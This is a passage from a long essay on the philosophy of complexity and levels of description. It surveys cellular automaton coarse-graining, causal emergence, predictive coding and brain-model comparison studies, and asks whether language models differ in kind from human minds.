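The example shows that the class belongs to the record. But the two observers don't disagree about the wheel, because anyone who knows its speed, the starting angle and the dividing lines can work out both records. Kolen and Pollack also argue that the wheel contains no stack, because a real stack can add and remove arbitrary symbols. That claim is about what the wheel could do, and it holds wherever the observer draws the lines.

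### Which regularities count

Gell-Mann and Lloyd's effective complexity measures a string's regularities and leaves out its randomness, so someone has to decide which features are regular and which are random. Gell-Mann conceded in *The Quark and the Jaguar* (1994) that complexity depends on the description's level of detail, its language, and what the people exchanging it already know.

Under Ay and colleagues' definition, a distribution qualifies only if the length of its shortest program plus its entropy is little more than the string's Kolmogorov complexity. The investigator chooses how much more to allow and what counts as a typical outcome, and may also rule out some distributions in advance.

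At about 0.77 bits per symbol, the shortest program for 100,000 symbols from the person with the two coins has about 77,000 bits. The theory that someone is tossing a single fair coin has a total of about 100,000 bits, and a table of which symbol tends to follow which has a total of about 80,000. With a tolerance of 25,000 bits, the fair coin theory qualifies, and because its program is very short, the text has almost no effective complexity. With a tolerance of 4,000 bits, the table qualifies but the fair coin theory doesn't. With a tolerance of a few bits, a theory must use more than the last symbol to predict the next one in order to qualify.

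In 2003 the philosopher James McAllister argued that, because of such choices, an object has no unique effective complexity. A long temperature record, for example, contains a daily cycle, a yearly cycle and slow changes in climate. Investigators with different interests will treat different parts as the regularity and the rest as noise. McAllister thought the effective complexity of a string with no physical interpretation would be close to zero, equal to its Kolmogorov complexity, or arbitrary, depending on the rule for picking out the regular part. He concluded that effective complexity is unsuitable as a measure of information content.

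Céspedes and Fuentes (2019), in *Effective complexity*, accept that an object's effective complexity is not unique, but argue that a well-defined context could in principle fix its value. The value would then be informative about the investigation as well as the object. This defends the measure but gives up the idea that the object alone determines its value. The coin text's effective complexity changes with the tolerance, but if two investigators agree on the tolerances, the computer and the permitted theories, they can't both be right if they report different values.

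### Coarse-graining a random-looking rule

Whether a system is predictable can also depend on how much detail an observer tracks. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no shortcut, so finding its state after a million steps takes about as much work as running a million steps. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether such cellular automata stay unpredictable for an observer who ignores small details.

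They used coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description by one that groups many detailed states into one. They divided the row of cells into blocks of N cells and replaced each block by a single cell, using a fixed table P. They accepted a grouping only if some new rule for the blocks gave exact results:

P(row after N steps of the old rule) = one step of the new rule on P(row)

Running the automaton and then blurring the result must give the same answer as blurring the row first and then running the new rule.

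The cellular automaton Rule 146 is an example of how complexity can depend on the level of description. It produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes black if its neighbourhood is 111, 100 or 001 (where 1 is black), and otherwise becomes white. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and called a block black only if all three cells were black.

Three black cells in a row require three overlapping neighbourhoods from that list. Nothing on the list can follow 001, because the next neighbourhood would have to begin with 01. Only 001 can follow 100, so a run that starts with 100 stops after two black cells. All three neighbourhoods must therefore be 111, which means that three black cells in a row can come only from five one step earlier. Those five can come only from seven, and the seven only from nine. So a block is black after three steps exactly when it and both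 neighbouring blocks were black at the start.

This is Rule 128 applied to blocks, which is easy to predict because every black region loses one block at each end per step. Ten adjacent black blocks surrounded by white ones disappear after five steps of Rule 128, or 15 steps of Rule 146. The prediction is exact, but it covers only solid black blocks. All the smaller structure that makes Rule 146 look random counts as white.

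Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. Where they mapped one elementary rule to another, the new rule was never more complex than the old one. They could not coarse-grain the other 16, including Rule 30, and did not know whether this was because of the limits of their computers or something deeper.

They could even turn Rule 110, the universal computer, into Rule 0. The pattern 01010 can appear in the starting row of Rule 110, but the rule never produces it. If a block of five cells counts as black only when it contains 01010, all blocks are white after one step of the new rule and stay white. The new rule is perfectly predictable and correctly describes a system that can carry out any computation, but it predicts only the absence of one pattern. "Next-token predictor" is a similarly coarse description. It correctly predicts that a model will return probabilities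 for one token, but it leaves open almost everything people want to know about the answer.

In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the two physicists argue that the chance of finding a coarse-graining approaches certainty as the blocks get larger. If so, almost every automaton has a simple large-scale description, and having one is little evidence that the automaton itself is simple.

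### The rock that runs every program

If descriptions are this flexible, perhaps anything can fit any description. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. A rock would then implement Othello-GPT, and we would learn nothing about a network by saying that it keeps track of a board.

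Putnam's argument relies on the fact that a rock never returns to exactly the same physical state, because its atoms keep moving and outside influences keep reaching it. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A and B in four seconds. Putnam would label the rock's physical states during the first and third seconds "A" and those during the second and fourth "B". Under these labels, the rock goes through the right states in the right order, and the laws of physics take it from each state to the next.

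David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a system implements a computation only if it would also have made the right transitions in circumstances that did not occur. A calculator that shows 6 for 3 + 3 would have shown 7 for 3 + 4. Someone who labels two successive states of a rock "3 + 3" and "6" has not specified what the rock would have done with 3 + 4, and had to do the addition themselves to choose the second label.

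Chalmers found this requirement still too weak. An object with a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings meets it for any automaton that takes no input, because someone can assign the automaton's states to combinations of clock time and dial setting. He therefore also required that the automaton's state consist of several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the object, and that these parts affect one another as the automaton's rules specify. With 64 components that can each be on or off, there are 2⁶⁴ possible states, about 18 billion billion, and the object has to behave correctly from every one of them. A rock still implements some trivial automata, such as one with a single state, but Chalmers saw no reason to think it implements a complicated one.

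The rock's labels differ in a similar way from the probes that researchers use on networks. Nanda and colleagues' probes for Othello-GPT are fixed lists of numbers that work on games the researchers did not use to fit them. Putnam's list of labels grows with every second of the computation, and the labels already on it are useless for the next second. When a system fits a description only because of the labels assigned to it, the complexity is in the labels.

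### The choice of language

The length of the key also limits how much changing the language can achieve. But the constant by which Kolmogorov complexity can differ between universal computers may be large. Standish points out that for any two strings, there are two universal computers that rank their complexity in opposite orders.

Such a computer is easy to design by modifying an ordinary universal computer U so that the single bit 0 makes it print a particular model's weights. If a program starts with 1, the new computer drops that bit and runs the rest as U would. The weights now have a complexity of one bit, and the complexity of everything else rises by at most one bit. But the designer had to build the weights into the machine, and a program that simulates this machine on U must contain them too. The constant is therefore about as large as the weights' complexity on U.

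Translating between ordinary programming languages takes much less. A one-megabyte translator could change the complexity of a 400-gigabyte file of weights by at most 0.00025% of the file's size. But the translator would be far longer than Karpathy's 200-line program, which is short partly because Python already handles a great deal. In a language with a built-in command for training transformers, the program might take one line. The choice of language therefore affects the length of the training code far more than it affects any large difference in complexity between two trained models.

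Computing time is a separate choice, and it can matter much more than the language, as it does for AlphaZero's trained weights.

### What a level lets someone predict

Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) proposes judging levels of description by the predictions they make possible. For Dennett, a pattern exists in data if the data can be described more efficiently than by listing every bit. An observer can accept errors in the description in exchange for brevity.

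In the Game of Life, a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Someone who thinks in terms of gliders can work out with one division that it will have moved 100 cells after 400 steps, provided nothing gets in its way, while someone who thinks only in terms of cells has to update the grid 400 times. Dennett imagined a pattern in the Game of Life large enough to work as a chess computer. An observer could usually predict its next move by looking for good chess moves, without calculating the state of any cell.

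Dennett allowed that two people may find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate. Both can make money by betting on their forecasts, and he thought there need be no further fact about which pattern is the real one. This standard allows different levels of description but still excludes many descriptions. Nobody could make money with Putnam's labels, because they can be assigned to the rock's states only after those states have occurred. By contrast, the account of how Claude counts characters led Gurnee and colleagues to expect that "@@" in the middle of a line might disturb a line break, and it did. Describing Claude as a "next-token predictor" would not have led them to this test.

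A system can also be complex at one scale and simple at another. The New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI) summarises a framework by Alexander Siegenfeld and Yaneer Bar-Yam that replaces the single number with a profile of how much information is needed to describe a system at each scale. If someone tosses 100 coins separately, describing the individual coins takes 100 bits, and describing larger scales takes none because no coins move together. If the coins are stuck together so they all land the same way, the description takes one bit at every scale from one coin to 100. Both profiles add up to 100 across the scales, which illustrates the framework's rule that structure at large scales reduces freedom at small ones.

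A pattern may still come from the method of observation, as it partly did with the wheel. *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (Wimsatt, 1994) proposes treating something as real, at any level, if people can detect it in several independent ways. If three methods each have a 20% chance of error and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8%.

The independence of different methods is easy to overestimate. Biologists once believed that bacterial cells had a compartment called the mesosome, which appeared under a variety of treatments. Its size and number depended on the treatment in ways that made no sense for a real part of a cell, and researchers eventually learned to produce or avoid it by changing the preparation. Probes and interventions have a similar weakness as evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board, because Li and colleagues used their probe to decide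 which activations to alter, so the two methods are not fully independent. The moves the model makes after the alteration are a better check, because the rules of Othello determine which moves are legal, regardless of the probe.

### Which levels do causal work

Intervention tests a level of description more strictly than prediction does, because a level can be useful for forecasts without showing what would happen if someone changed the system. When Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc on Othello-GPT's internal board, the predicted moves changed to fit the new position. The researchers could not have used a random grouping of the same activations to work out what to alter or what to expect.

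In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel tries to measure how much each level contributes to a system's causal workings. (The journal *Patterns* published a version in January 2026 as *Quantifying emergent complexity*.) He gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. Someone who knew the state of every particle in the room could predict the reading. But only the temperature was necessary for it, not the exact arrangement of particles, because many other arrangements would have led to the same reading.

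Hoel's measure asks how reliably each state leads to a particular next state, and how far different states have different effects. For a level with n states, all treated as equally likely interventions, the formulas are

determinism = 1 − (average entropy of the next state, given the present one) / log₂ n

specificity = (entropy of the next state, averaged over all present ones) / log₂ n

score = determinism + specificity − 1

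The second formula uses the entropy of the mixture of all the next-state probabilities. A score of 1 means that every state has one certain effect, which no other state shares.

Suppose a system has four states. From state 1 or 2 it moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from 3 or 4 it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. Merging 1 and 2 into one state removes some of the uncertainty, and merging 3 and 4 removes the rest.

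| Grouping | Determinism | Specificity | Score | Effective information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 separate | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| 1 and 2 together | 0.58 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.92 bits |
| 1 and 2 together, 3 and 4 together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |

The score rises by 0.5 in total, which Hoel calls the system's causal emergence. The last column shows the measure he and his colleagues used in 2013, which multiplies the score by log₂ n. This older measure shows no gain at the top level, because the smaller number of states cancels out the greater certainty. Hoel uses a similar system with eight states to argue that the older measure missed real cases of causal emergence.

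Hoel's new measure, emergent complexity, is the entropy of the shares that successive groupings contribute to the gain. Here the two steps contribute 0.08 and 0.42, or 16% and 84% of the total, which gives about 0.63 bits. Equal shares would give 1 bit. Hoel compared two eight-state systems. In the first, about two thirds of the gain came from the last grouping, and the emergent complexity was 1.67 bits. The second had extra structure inside its two main groups, so intermediate levels contributed more, and its emergent complexity was 2.07 bits. But its total gain was only 0.13, compared with 0.27 for the first. Because the measure depends on how widely the contributions are spread over the levels, a system can rank as more complex even though its higher levels add less.

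The theory also allows for systems in which higher levels add nothing. On a closed ring of cells, Rule 15 gives every row exactly one successor, and no two rows have the same successor. The cell-by-cell description already scores 1, the maximum, so no coarser description can improve on it.

Hoel's approach still leaves choices to the investigator. Critics of the earlier theory objected to treating all states as equally likely interventions, since many states may rarely occur. Hoel answers that the new scores can show gains even when states are weighted by how often they actually occur. *Emergence*, a 2025 review covering fields from physics to sociology, notes that Hoel's theory requires a coarse-graining strategy in advance and that large systems require a lot of computation. In the new version, the investigator has to choose one path through the possible groupings. In the four-state system,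 someone could just as well combine states 3 and 4 first. Eight states already allow 4,140 different groupings, so checking every grouping of a language model's states is infeasible.

In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extend the theory to all the groupings at once. They report that usually only a small subset of the possible levels contributes to a system's causal workings. This helps answer the worry that every description is as good as any other, although the finding comes from simple systems.

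A deeper objection is that the gains at higher levels come from ignorance, because someone who knew every relevant detail would have no uncertainty to reduce. Hoel replies that a description with no uncertainty might have to cover the entire universe, which nobody could intervene on from outside. This reply defends the use of higher levels in ordinary science, but it doesn't show that the gains would exist without the boundaries that scientists draw around the systems they study.

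### Comparisons with a definite answer

A quantity can depend on a choice of description and still be objective. Standish gives the example of entropy in physics, which depends on the number of microscopic states that fit a given temperature, pressure and so on. Two observers who choose the same microscopic and macroscopic descriptions will agree on its value.

Comparisons of complexity can work in the same way. For transformers given a fixed amount of training and required to predict 48 steps ahead, Rule 54 contained more learnable structure than Rule 15 or Rule 30. Other researchers can test this by repeating the experiment. Rule 30 becomes learnable if the transformers predict only 8 steps ahead, but this doesn't contradict the result for 48 steps.

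The objection from levels therefore undermines both the argument that a model is simple because it is matrix multiplication and the argument that it is complex because it has many weights. Each side has to say which level of description it means, in what language it is measuring complexity, and how much computing the observer can do.

People often compare a machine at one level with a person at another, as when they say that the machine multiplies numbers while the person considers reasons. A fair comparison would match the multiplications with the firing of neurons, or the machine's handling of a task with the person's. The two may still differ. At the level of the board, Othello-GPT and a human player keep track of the same discs, but one level down, they differ in how they work out who holds each square.

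## The argument that humans are prediction machines too

In his February 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander compares people and language models one level at a time. He was responding to Piper's article and to those of her readers who insisted that a chatbot is still next-token prediction with some extra layers on top. Alexander thinks this view confuses levels. He argues that at any level where a model predicts the next token, a person predicts the next piece of sensory input, and that where this describes a person poorly, it describes a model poorly too.

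### From evolution down to circuits

Alexander starts with whatever designed the system. For humans this is evolution, which selected genomes for survival and reproduction. A genome is too small to contain the vocabulary of a language or the face of a particular mother, so evolution produced brains that learn. (The human genome comes to about 750 megabytes, at two bits for each of its three billion base pairs, while a brain has something like 100 trillion connections.) AI companies similarly can't write down everything a model should know, so they give it a learning procedure.

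The next level is the learning procedure. According to Alexander, the brain constantly tries to predict what it will sense next, then adjusts its connections in ways that would have made the prediction more accurate. He calls this a close but not exact counterpart of next-token prediction.

The next level down is the world model that the brain's learning produces, because the best way to predict the sight and sound of an attacking tiger is to know about tigers, for example that they pounce. Alexander thinks a language model probably ends up with a world model too. The lowest level is the circuits that carry out the computation, which are strange in both cases. He cites the study of Claude's line breaks, which describes curves in six dimensions, and research describing how brain cells that track location use a doughnut-shaped structure in a high-dimensional space. People can't find such structures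 in themselves by introspection, and asking Claude wouldn't have revealed the ones it uses.

### Why arithmetic isn't about reproduction

Alexander compares next-token prediction with reproduction to explain why a system's objective need not appear in its thoughts. Evolution selected human brains for their effects on survival and reproduction, but a person working out a sum isn't thinking about either, even as a distant reason to get the right answer. A monk can take a vow of celibacy even though evolution shaped his brain for having children. Alexander argues that prediction works the same way. A child learns addition partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but to the child it feels like doing sums.

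Alexander admits that comparing reproduction to next-token prediction mixes two levels. Reproduction is evolution's criterion, so it corresponds to the company's profit, while next-token prediction corresponds to sensory prediction. He uses reproduction because his opponents may not know the theory that brains learn by prediction. The comparison also works even if that theory is false, because evolution alone shows that a narrow criterion can produce a mind that thinks about other things.

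The objective can still help explain behavior. Evolution's criterion helps to explain why people crave sugar, and next-token prediction helped McCoy's team foresee which ciphers GPT-4 would get wrong. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten gave the example of invented court cases and web links, which are easier to anticipate if one thinks of the model as writing text that could plausibly have appeared in its training data rather than as truthfully answering a question. Alexander could accept this, since he is discussing what goes on inside the model, not which errors to expect.

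Alexander concludes that nothing at any of these levels supports the claim that humans do "REAL THOUGHT" while AIs simply predict tokens. He expects "some algorithmic differences, and some of those might be important", and attributes them to the two systems' different prediction tasks and histories. He doesn't conclude that models are conscious or as intelligent as people. When one reader thought he was arguing that models are about as intelligent as people, another pointed out that he was only rejecting one argument against their intelligence.

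But he is too confident about what the learned systems have in common. He writes that people and AIs both do mathematics by remembering the order of operations and carrying the one. When Lindsey's team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, however, they found two parallel routes, and carrying the one appeared only in the model's explanation. A newer model that writes out its working may carry the one on the page, but researchers still have to examine the computation behind each token to find out whether it resembles a person's.

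### One cycle of prediction, error and update

The theory behind Alexander's second level is predictive coding, the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from the errors. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published its classic model, which describes the visual system, in 1999. According to *Language Processing as Cue Integration*, the model's connections from higher areas to lower ones carry predictions of the lower areas' activity. Connections in the other direction carry only the error, the difference between the predicted and actual activity.

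Suppose the activity in a lower area is 10. The area above it holds an estimate of 4, and the connection between them has a strength of 2, so the prediction is 4 × 2 = 8 and the error is 2. The higher area first corrects its estimate, by a small fraction (here 0.1) of the connection strength times the error:

new estimate = 4 + 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 4.4

The prediction is now 8.8 and the error 1.2. The connection then changes too, by a much smaller fraction (here 0.01) of the estimate times the error:

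new strength = 2 + 0.01 × 4.4 × 1.2 ≈ 2.05

This brings the prediction to about 9.03. Correcting the estimate is perception, and takes a fraction of a second. Changing the connection is learning, which builds up over many such cycles.

A language model's training resembles the second correction, since an error changes the weights. But the finished model takes in each new token without calculating how wrong its prediction was. Training also compares predictions with the actual token only at the model's output, whereas in Rao and Ballard's scheme every area predicts the one below. Their model worked on still images, so it predicted present activity elsewhere in the brain, not the next moment. The phrase "predicting the next sense-datum" fits later versions of the theory better than this one.

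*A neuro-cognitive model of comprehension based on prediction and unification* describes how the theory extends to language. The lowest level handles sounds and the highest handles meaning, with syllables, words and phrases in between. Expectations about meaning inform expectations about words, and so on down to the sounds, and each level compares its expectations with the input it receives.

Neuroscientists take predictive coding seriously but have not settled on it as a general theory of the brain. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, calls how the brain learns perhaps the most important open question in neuroscience and ranks predictive coding among the most prominent theories of it. *Brain-AI convergence*, a 2026 review, is more favourable and presents the brain's language processing as hierarchical predictive coding. A commenter on Astral Codex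 Ten objected that most versions of the theory don't make prediction the only way the mind works, and that the theory may apply mainly to sensory areas.

There is good evidence that people form expectations about language. Unexpected words cause a stronger brain response about 400 milliseconds after they begin, and people read predictable words faster. But Alexander's second level depends on the larger claim that the brain acquires most of its abilities by reducing prediction errors. People could form expectations without learning that way.

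### Matching language models to brain recordings

If brains and language models both learn language by predicting it, they might end up with similar internal representations. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, tested this with 43 models and three existing sets of brain recordings. They gave each model the same sentences or stories that people had read or heard during the recordings. They fitted a linear regression from each model's activations to the brain responses on part of the material, then tested its predictions on the rest. Because brain recordings are noisy, they divided the correlation between predicted and measured responses by an estimate of the highest correlation any model could achieve.

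The best model, GPT2-xl, reached nearly 100% of this ceiling on two of the datasets and 32% on the third, in which people listened to stories. On the two datasets where it did best, however, reaching the ceiling meant a correlation of only 0.32 or 0.17 between the predicted and recorded activity.

Models that predicted the next word better also tended to match the brain better, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, showed no such relationship. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. They also found that GPT2-xl scored about 51% on average before any training. They suggested that a network's architecture might play the part that evolution plays for the brain, which would fit Alexander's outermost level. But Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed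 the recordings and found that, in the main dataset, the untrained models' scores reflected little more than each sentence's length and position in the passage. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) discusses the reanalysis and concludes that researchers still have no criterion for telling a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation.

*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) reports a more direct test of prediction. Fifty people went through the transcript of a 30-minute podcast and guessed every word before seeing it. They guessed 28% correctly, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". The words that people predicted well were largely those that GPT-2 predicted well, with a correlation of 0.79.

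Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on their brains then listened to the same podcast without being asked to guess anything. Goldstein and colleagues represented each word as a list of numbers, and a regression on those numbers could partly predict the patients' brain activity as early as 800 milliseconds before the word began, with better results for predictable words. The researchers concluded that brains and language models both predict the next word, register how unexpected it was when it arrives, and represent words according to their context, but that their internal mechanisms differ.

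Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, argue that neither kind of result requires the brain to be a predictor. They compared 97 representations of language, from various models, with brain scans of five people listening to podcasts. How well a representation matched the brain correlated with how well it predicted the next word (0.847), but also with how useful it was for reconstructing the other 96 representations (0.864) and how well it transferred to a system that translates English into German (0.780). None of the five spoke fluent German, so the last correlation doesn't suggest that their brains were translating the podcasts. A representation that contains many kinds of information about language will do well on all of these measures.

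Antonello and Huth also compared the layers of GPT-2. The last layers are the best at predicting the next word, but the layers that best matched the brain were 60% to 80% of the way through the network. In the smaller version of GPT-2, adding the last layer to the best-matching one explained no more activity anywhere in the brain. If some brain area represented next-word predictions the way GPT-2 does, the last layer should have helped there. Antonello and Huth don't regard this as evidence against predictive coding, which might involve more abstract predictions or ones that a scanner can't detect. They do complain that the theory makes few unique predictions.

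*Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) tests another explanation for the brain activity before a word begins, in people listening to Sherlock Holmes stories. The word before "Holmes" is probably "Sherlock", so a regression that starts from "Holmes" can predict the brain's response to "Sherlock", making it look as though the brain had anticipated "Holmes". To check this, the team replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the speech, which can't anticipate anything. The same analysis still found both supposed signs of prediction, including in the podcast from Goldstein's study, and correcting for the links between neighbouring words did not remove them. Schönmann and colleagues still think that people predict language, but they conclude that with this method it is hard to tell whether the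 brain or the regression is doing the predicting.

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, suggested that the brain predicts over several timescales, while language models mainly predict nearby words. Using scans of 304 people, they found that a language model matched brain activity better when they added information about words further ahead. The same doubt applies to this result, since later words carry information about earlier ones whether or not the brain has predicted those later words.

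More recent studies have weakened the evidence linking a model's success at prediction to how well it matches the brain. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes work by Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues in which models trained on 100 million words matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions, and further improvement in prediction did not improve the match. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), models trained on 300 billion tokens matched the brain best after only the first 2 to 8 billion. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that a layer's success at prediction is not enough to explain how well it matches the brain.

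The match seems at least partly real. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) found that it depends on the models' main, general features, not on quirks of particular models. But the comparison covers only the brain's language network, which is separate from much of what people use for reasoning, and even there the match isn't one-to-one. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) gives the example that language models learn to predict line breaks, which isn't part of ordinary human competence in a language.

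So the recordings don't establish that brains and models acquired language in the same way. If brains turned out to learn by a quite different rule, Alexander would have to rewrite his second level, but a critic would still have to explain why a simple training objective rules out thought when natural selection did not.

### Senses, bodies, data and practice

A language model's input is already the product of human minds. A person has to form the idea of a tiger from light and sound, while the model receives the word "tiger" in sentences written by people who already knew what tigers do. Many current models also train on images, which narrows this gap. Alexander mentions the difference between tokens and sensory data but leaves it for a later essay.

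Large language models also learn from far more words than children do. Hosseini's team chose 100 million words as a realistic amount for a developing child. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 110,000 times as many. Including what the child sees changes the comparison. Yann LeCun, who doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some 50 times the data in the text used to train the largest models. Much of that visual data is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to talk, so vision can't fully explain how children manage with so few words. Part of the explanation may be what evolution built into the brain.

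Several commenters on Astral Codex Ten thought the essay's main omission was action. One pointed out that a creature that only wanted to predict its input well should be happy in a dark room, eating bland oatmeal and meeting nobody. Most people would find this a torment, and they look for new experiences instead. In a different exchange, a reader described neuroscientist Karl Friston's view that the brain can reduce its errors either by improving its predictions or by acting to change what it senses. On this view, someone who expects to be fed and finds an empty plate reduces the error by looking for food. That would answer the objection about the dark room, but it would stretch "prediction" to cover hunger and the search for a meal. A language model in pretraining has nothing comparable, because it can't choose what text comes next.

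Other comments drew on Max Bennett's book *A Brief History of Intelligence*. As one reader summarised it, animals choose actions by their consequences, try out plans in imagination and form habits through reward, and language models lack this loop between action and feedback. The contrast is clear for a base model, but less so for a model that has been through reinforcement learning or one that runs code and reads the result before its next step. Engineers still choose the reward scores and apply them during training, whereas a person's hunger and pain come from a body that has to be kept alive.

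People also keep learning throughout their lives, while a model's weights usually stay fixed once its developers release it. This difference came up in a long argument in the comments about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Researchers at Apple had reported in 2025 that the models of the time failed when there were many disks. A critic of the models insisted that almost anyone could solve the eight-disk version, which takes 255 moves. An opponent cited a study in which 37% of undergraduates could not solve the five-disk version in their heads. The critic then conceded that the comparison was complicated, because people get good at tedious tasks through practice, while a model that can't update its weights does everything as if for the first time.

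A model with fixed weights can still use what appears earlier in the same conversation, and developers can store notes for it to read later. People with severe amnesia are in a somewhat similar position, and they can still reason. Fixed weights are therefore a poor argument that a model can't think at all, but they do make it change over time very differently from a person.

Alexander allows for important differences, which could include all of these, but his wording is too narrow. He attributes the differences to what each system had to predict and to its evolutionary history. Having to eat and learning for 80 years instead of stopping at release are not differences in what a system had to predict, and at least the second is a difference in the learning procedure itself.

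### Similar procedures, different products

Alexander's essay makes a parity argument, which succeeds against the claim it addresses. If prediction shaped people too, being shaped by it can't be what sets them apart from machines. Even if the theory about brains is wrong, the comparison with evolution still shows that a simple objective doesn't imply an absence of thought.

One commenter on Astral Codex Ten went further than the essay, writing that it had moved him towards believing that current AI is somewhere on a spectrum of consciousness. Such a shift might rest on the idea that similar procedures can only produce systems that differ in degree. Another commenter asked why the essay should count as evidence of consciousness.

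The same process can produce things that differ in kind. Natural selection produced both bats and oak trees, so calling a bat "just a product of natural selection" doesn't distinguish it from an oak. Yet a bat has a nervous system, and this is a difference in kind because an oak doesn't have even a small or simple one.

The same thing happens with learning procedures. Engineers use backpropagation to train both networks that continue text and networks that find tumours in medical scans, and the second kind can't write a sentence. Similar procedures can produce very different systems when they start from different materials or work on different data, and brains and language models differ in both.

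Different learning procedures do not necessarily produce different systems. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten observed that reinforcement learning alone could in principle arrive at the same weights as next-token prediction, although in practice the search would be hopeless. The two models would then have identical abilities.

The parity argument therefore leaves open whether humans and language models differ in kind. It removes one reason for thinking they differ but gives no reason to think they don't. Similarly, people had to examine oaks to learn that they have no nerves, because nobody could have worked that out from the theory of natural selection.

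## What would make humans and machines differ in kind

A bat differs in kind from an oak because the oak has no nervous system. But the two share an ancestor, a single-celled organism that lived more than a billion years ago. A chain of parents and offspring leads from the bat back to that organism and forward to the oak, and no parent in it differs much from its offspring. If "different in kind" meant that no series of small steps connects two things, bats and oaks would differ only in degree.

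### Four meanings of "differ in kind"

People use the phrase in at least four ways.

- One thing may lack a property that the other has, as the oak lacks nerves.
- There may be no series of small steps from one thing to the other. A gold atom has 79 protons and a mercury atom has 80, and nothing lies between them.
- The two may work by different mechanisms. A mechanical watch counts the swings of a small wheel, while a quartz watch counts the vibrations of a crystal.
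- The two may belong to different natural classes, which are groups whose members have so much in common that people can learn about all of them by studying a few. Gold is a natural class. Yellow metal is not, because some of it is gold and some is brass.

Two things can differ in kind in one of these ways and only in degree in another. The two watches have different kinds of mechanism, but they differ only in degree as timekeepers, since one gains or loses several seconds a day and the other less than a second.

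The first meaning needs a restriction, because any two things differ in some property. The dispute about language models concerns properties that matter to having a mind, such as reasoning, meaning, belief and experience. Part of the answer is obvious for the last two meanings, since brains and chips are different mechanisms, and people belong to an animal species while models don't. These differences don't settle whether models think, just as having a quartz crystal doesn't settle whether a watch tells the time.

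### Descartes's two tests

In part five of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the philosopher René Descartes described two ways to recognise a machine that looked and moved like a person. The first was conversation. He accepted that someone could build a machine that utters words, even in response to what people do to it. But he thought no machine could arrange words into a sensible answer to whatever anyone said.

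Descartes's second test was general problem-solving. He wrote that a machine might do some things better than any person but would fail at others. He thought that reason can be used in every situation, whereas a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action, and that no machine could in practice hold enough arrangements for all the situations of life. He used the same two tests to separate people from animals. He took failure to show that reason was absent rather than weak, so this is a difference in kind in the first sense.

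Descartes's reason for expecting machines to fail depends on their operations being simple. If each part handles only one situation, a machine that can discuss anything needs a part for every situation. Lookup tables have this problem, but other machines can work differently. For example, the small transformer that adds by rotation uses one method for all its sums.

Machines now do well on the first test. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, the judges took it for the person 73% of the time.

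In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2024) argues that language explains much of the models' success. He observes that the only AI systems that can draw reasonable conclusions across many subjects are those trained on large amounts of text, and he attributes this to how compact text is. *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, hardly more than 30 seconds of low-quality video. The book leaves out most of the detail that makes video so hard to predict and keeps what people care about.

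The second test is harder to apply, since no list of tasks covers all the situations of life. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, at least consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of the games. The best model at the time scored 0.5%, which could easily have been mistaken for proof that models lacked an ability. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context.

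The foundation doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence, and a set of games leaves out most of life. A good conversation doesn't prove that a system reasons either, since Blockhead could hold one. But Descartes expected machines to fail because they are machines, and a score near zero in March turned out to be poor evidence for his view.

### Reasoning about relations

Charles Darwin rejected Descartes's division between people and animals. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) he wrote that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though great, is "one of degree and not of kind". He pointed out that an ape's mind is further from a lamprey's than from a human's, and that countless intermediate animals fill that larger gap.

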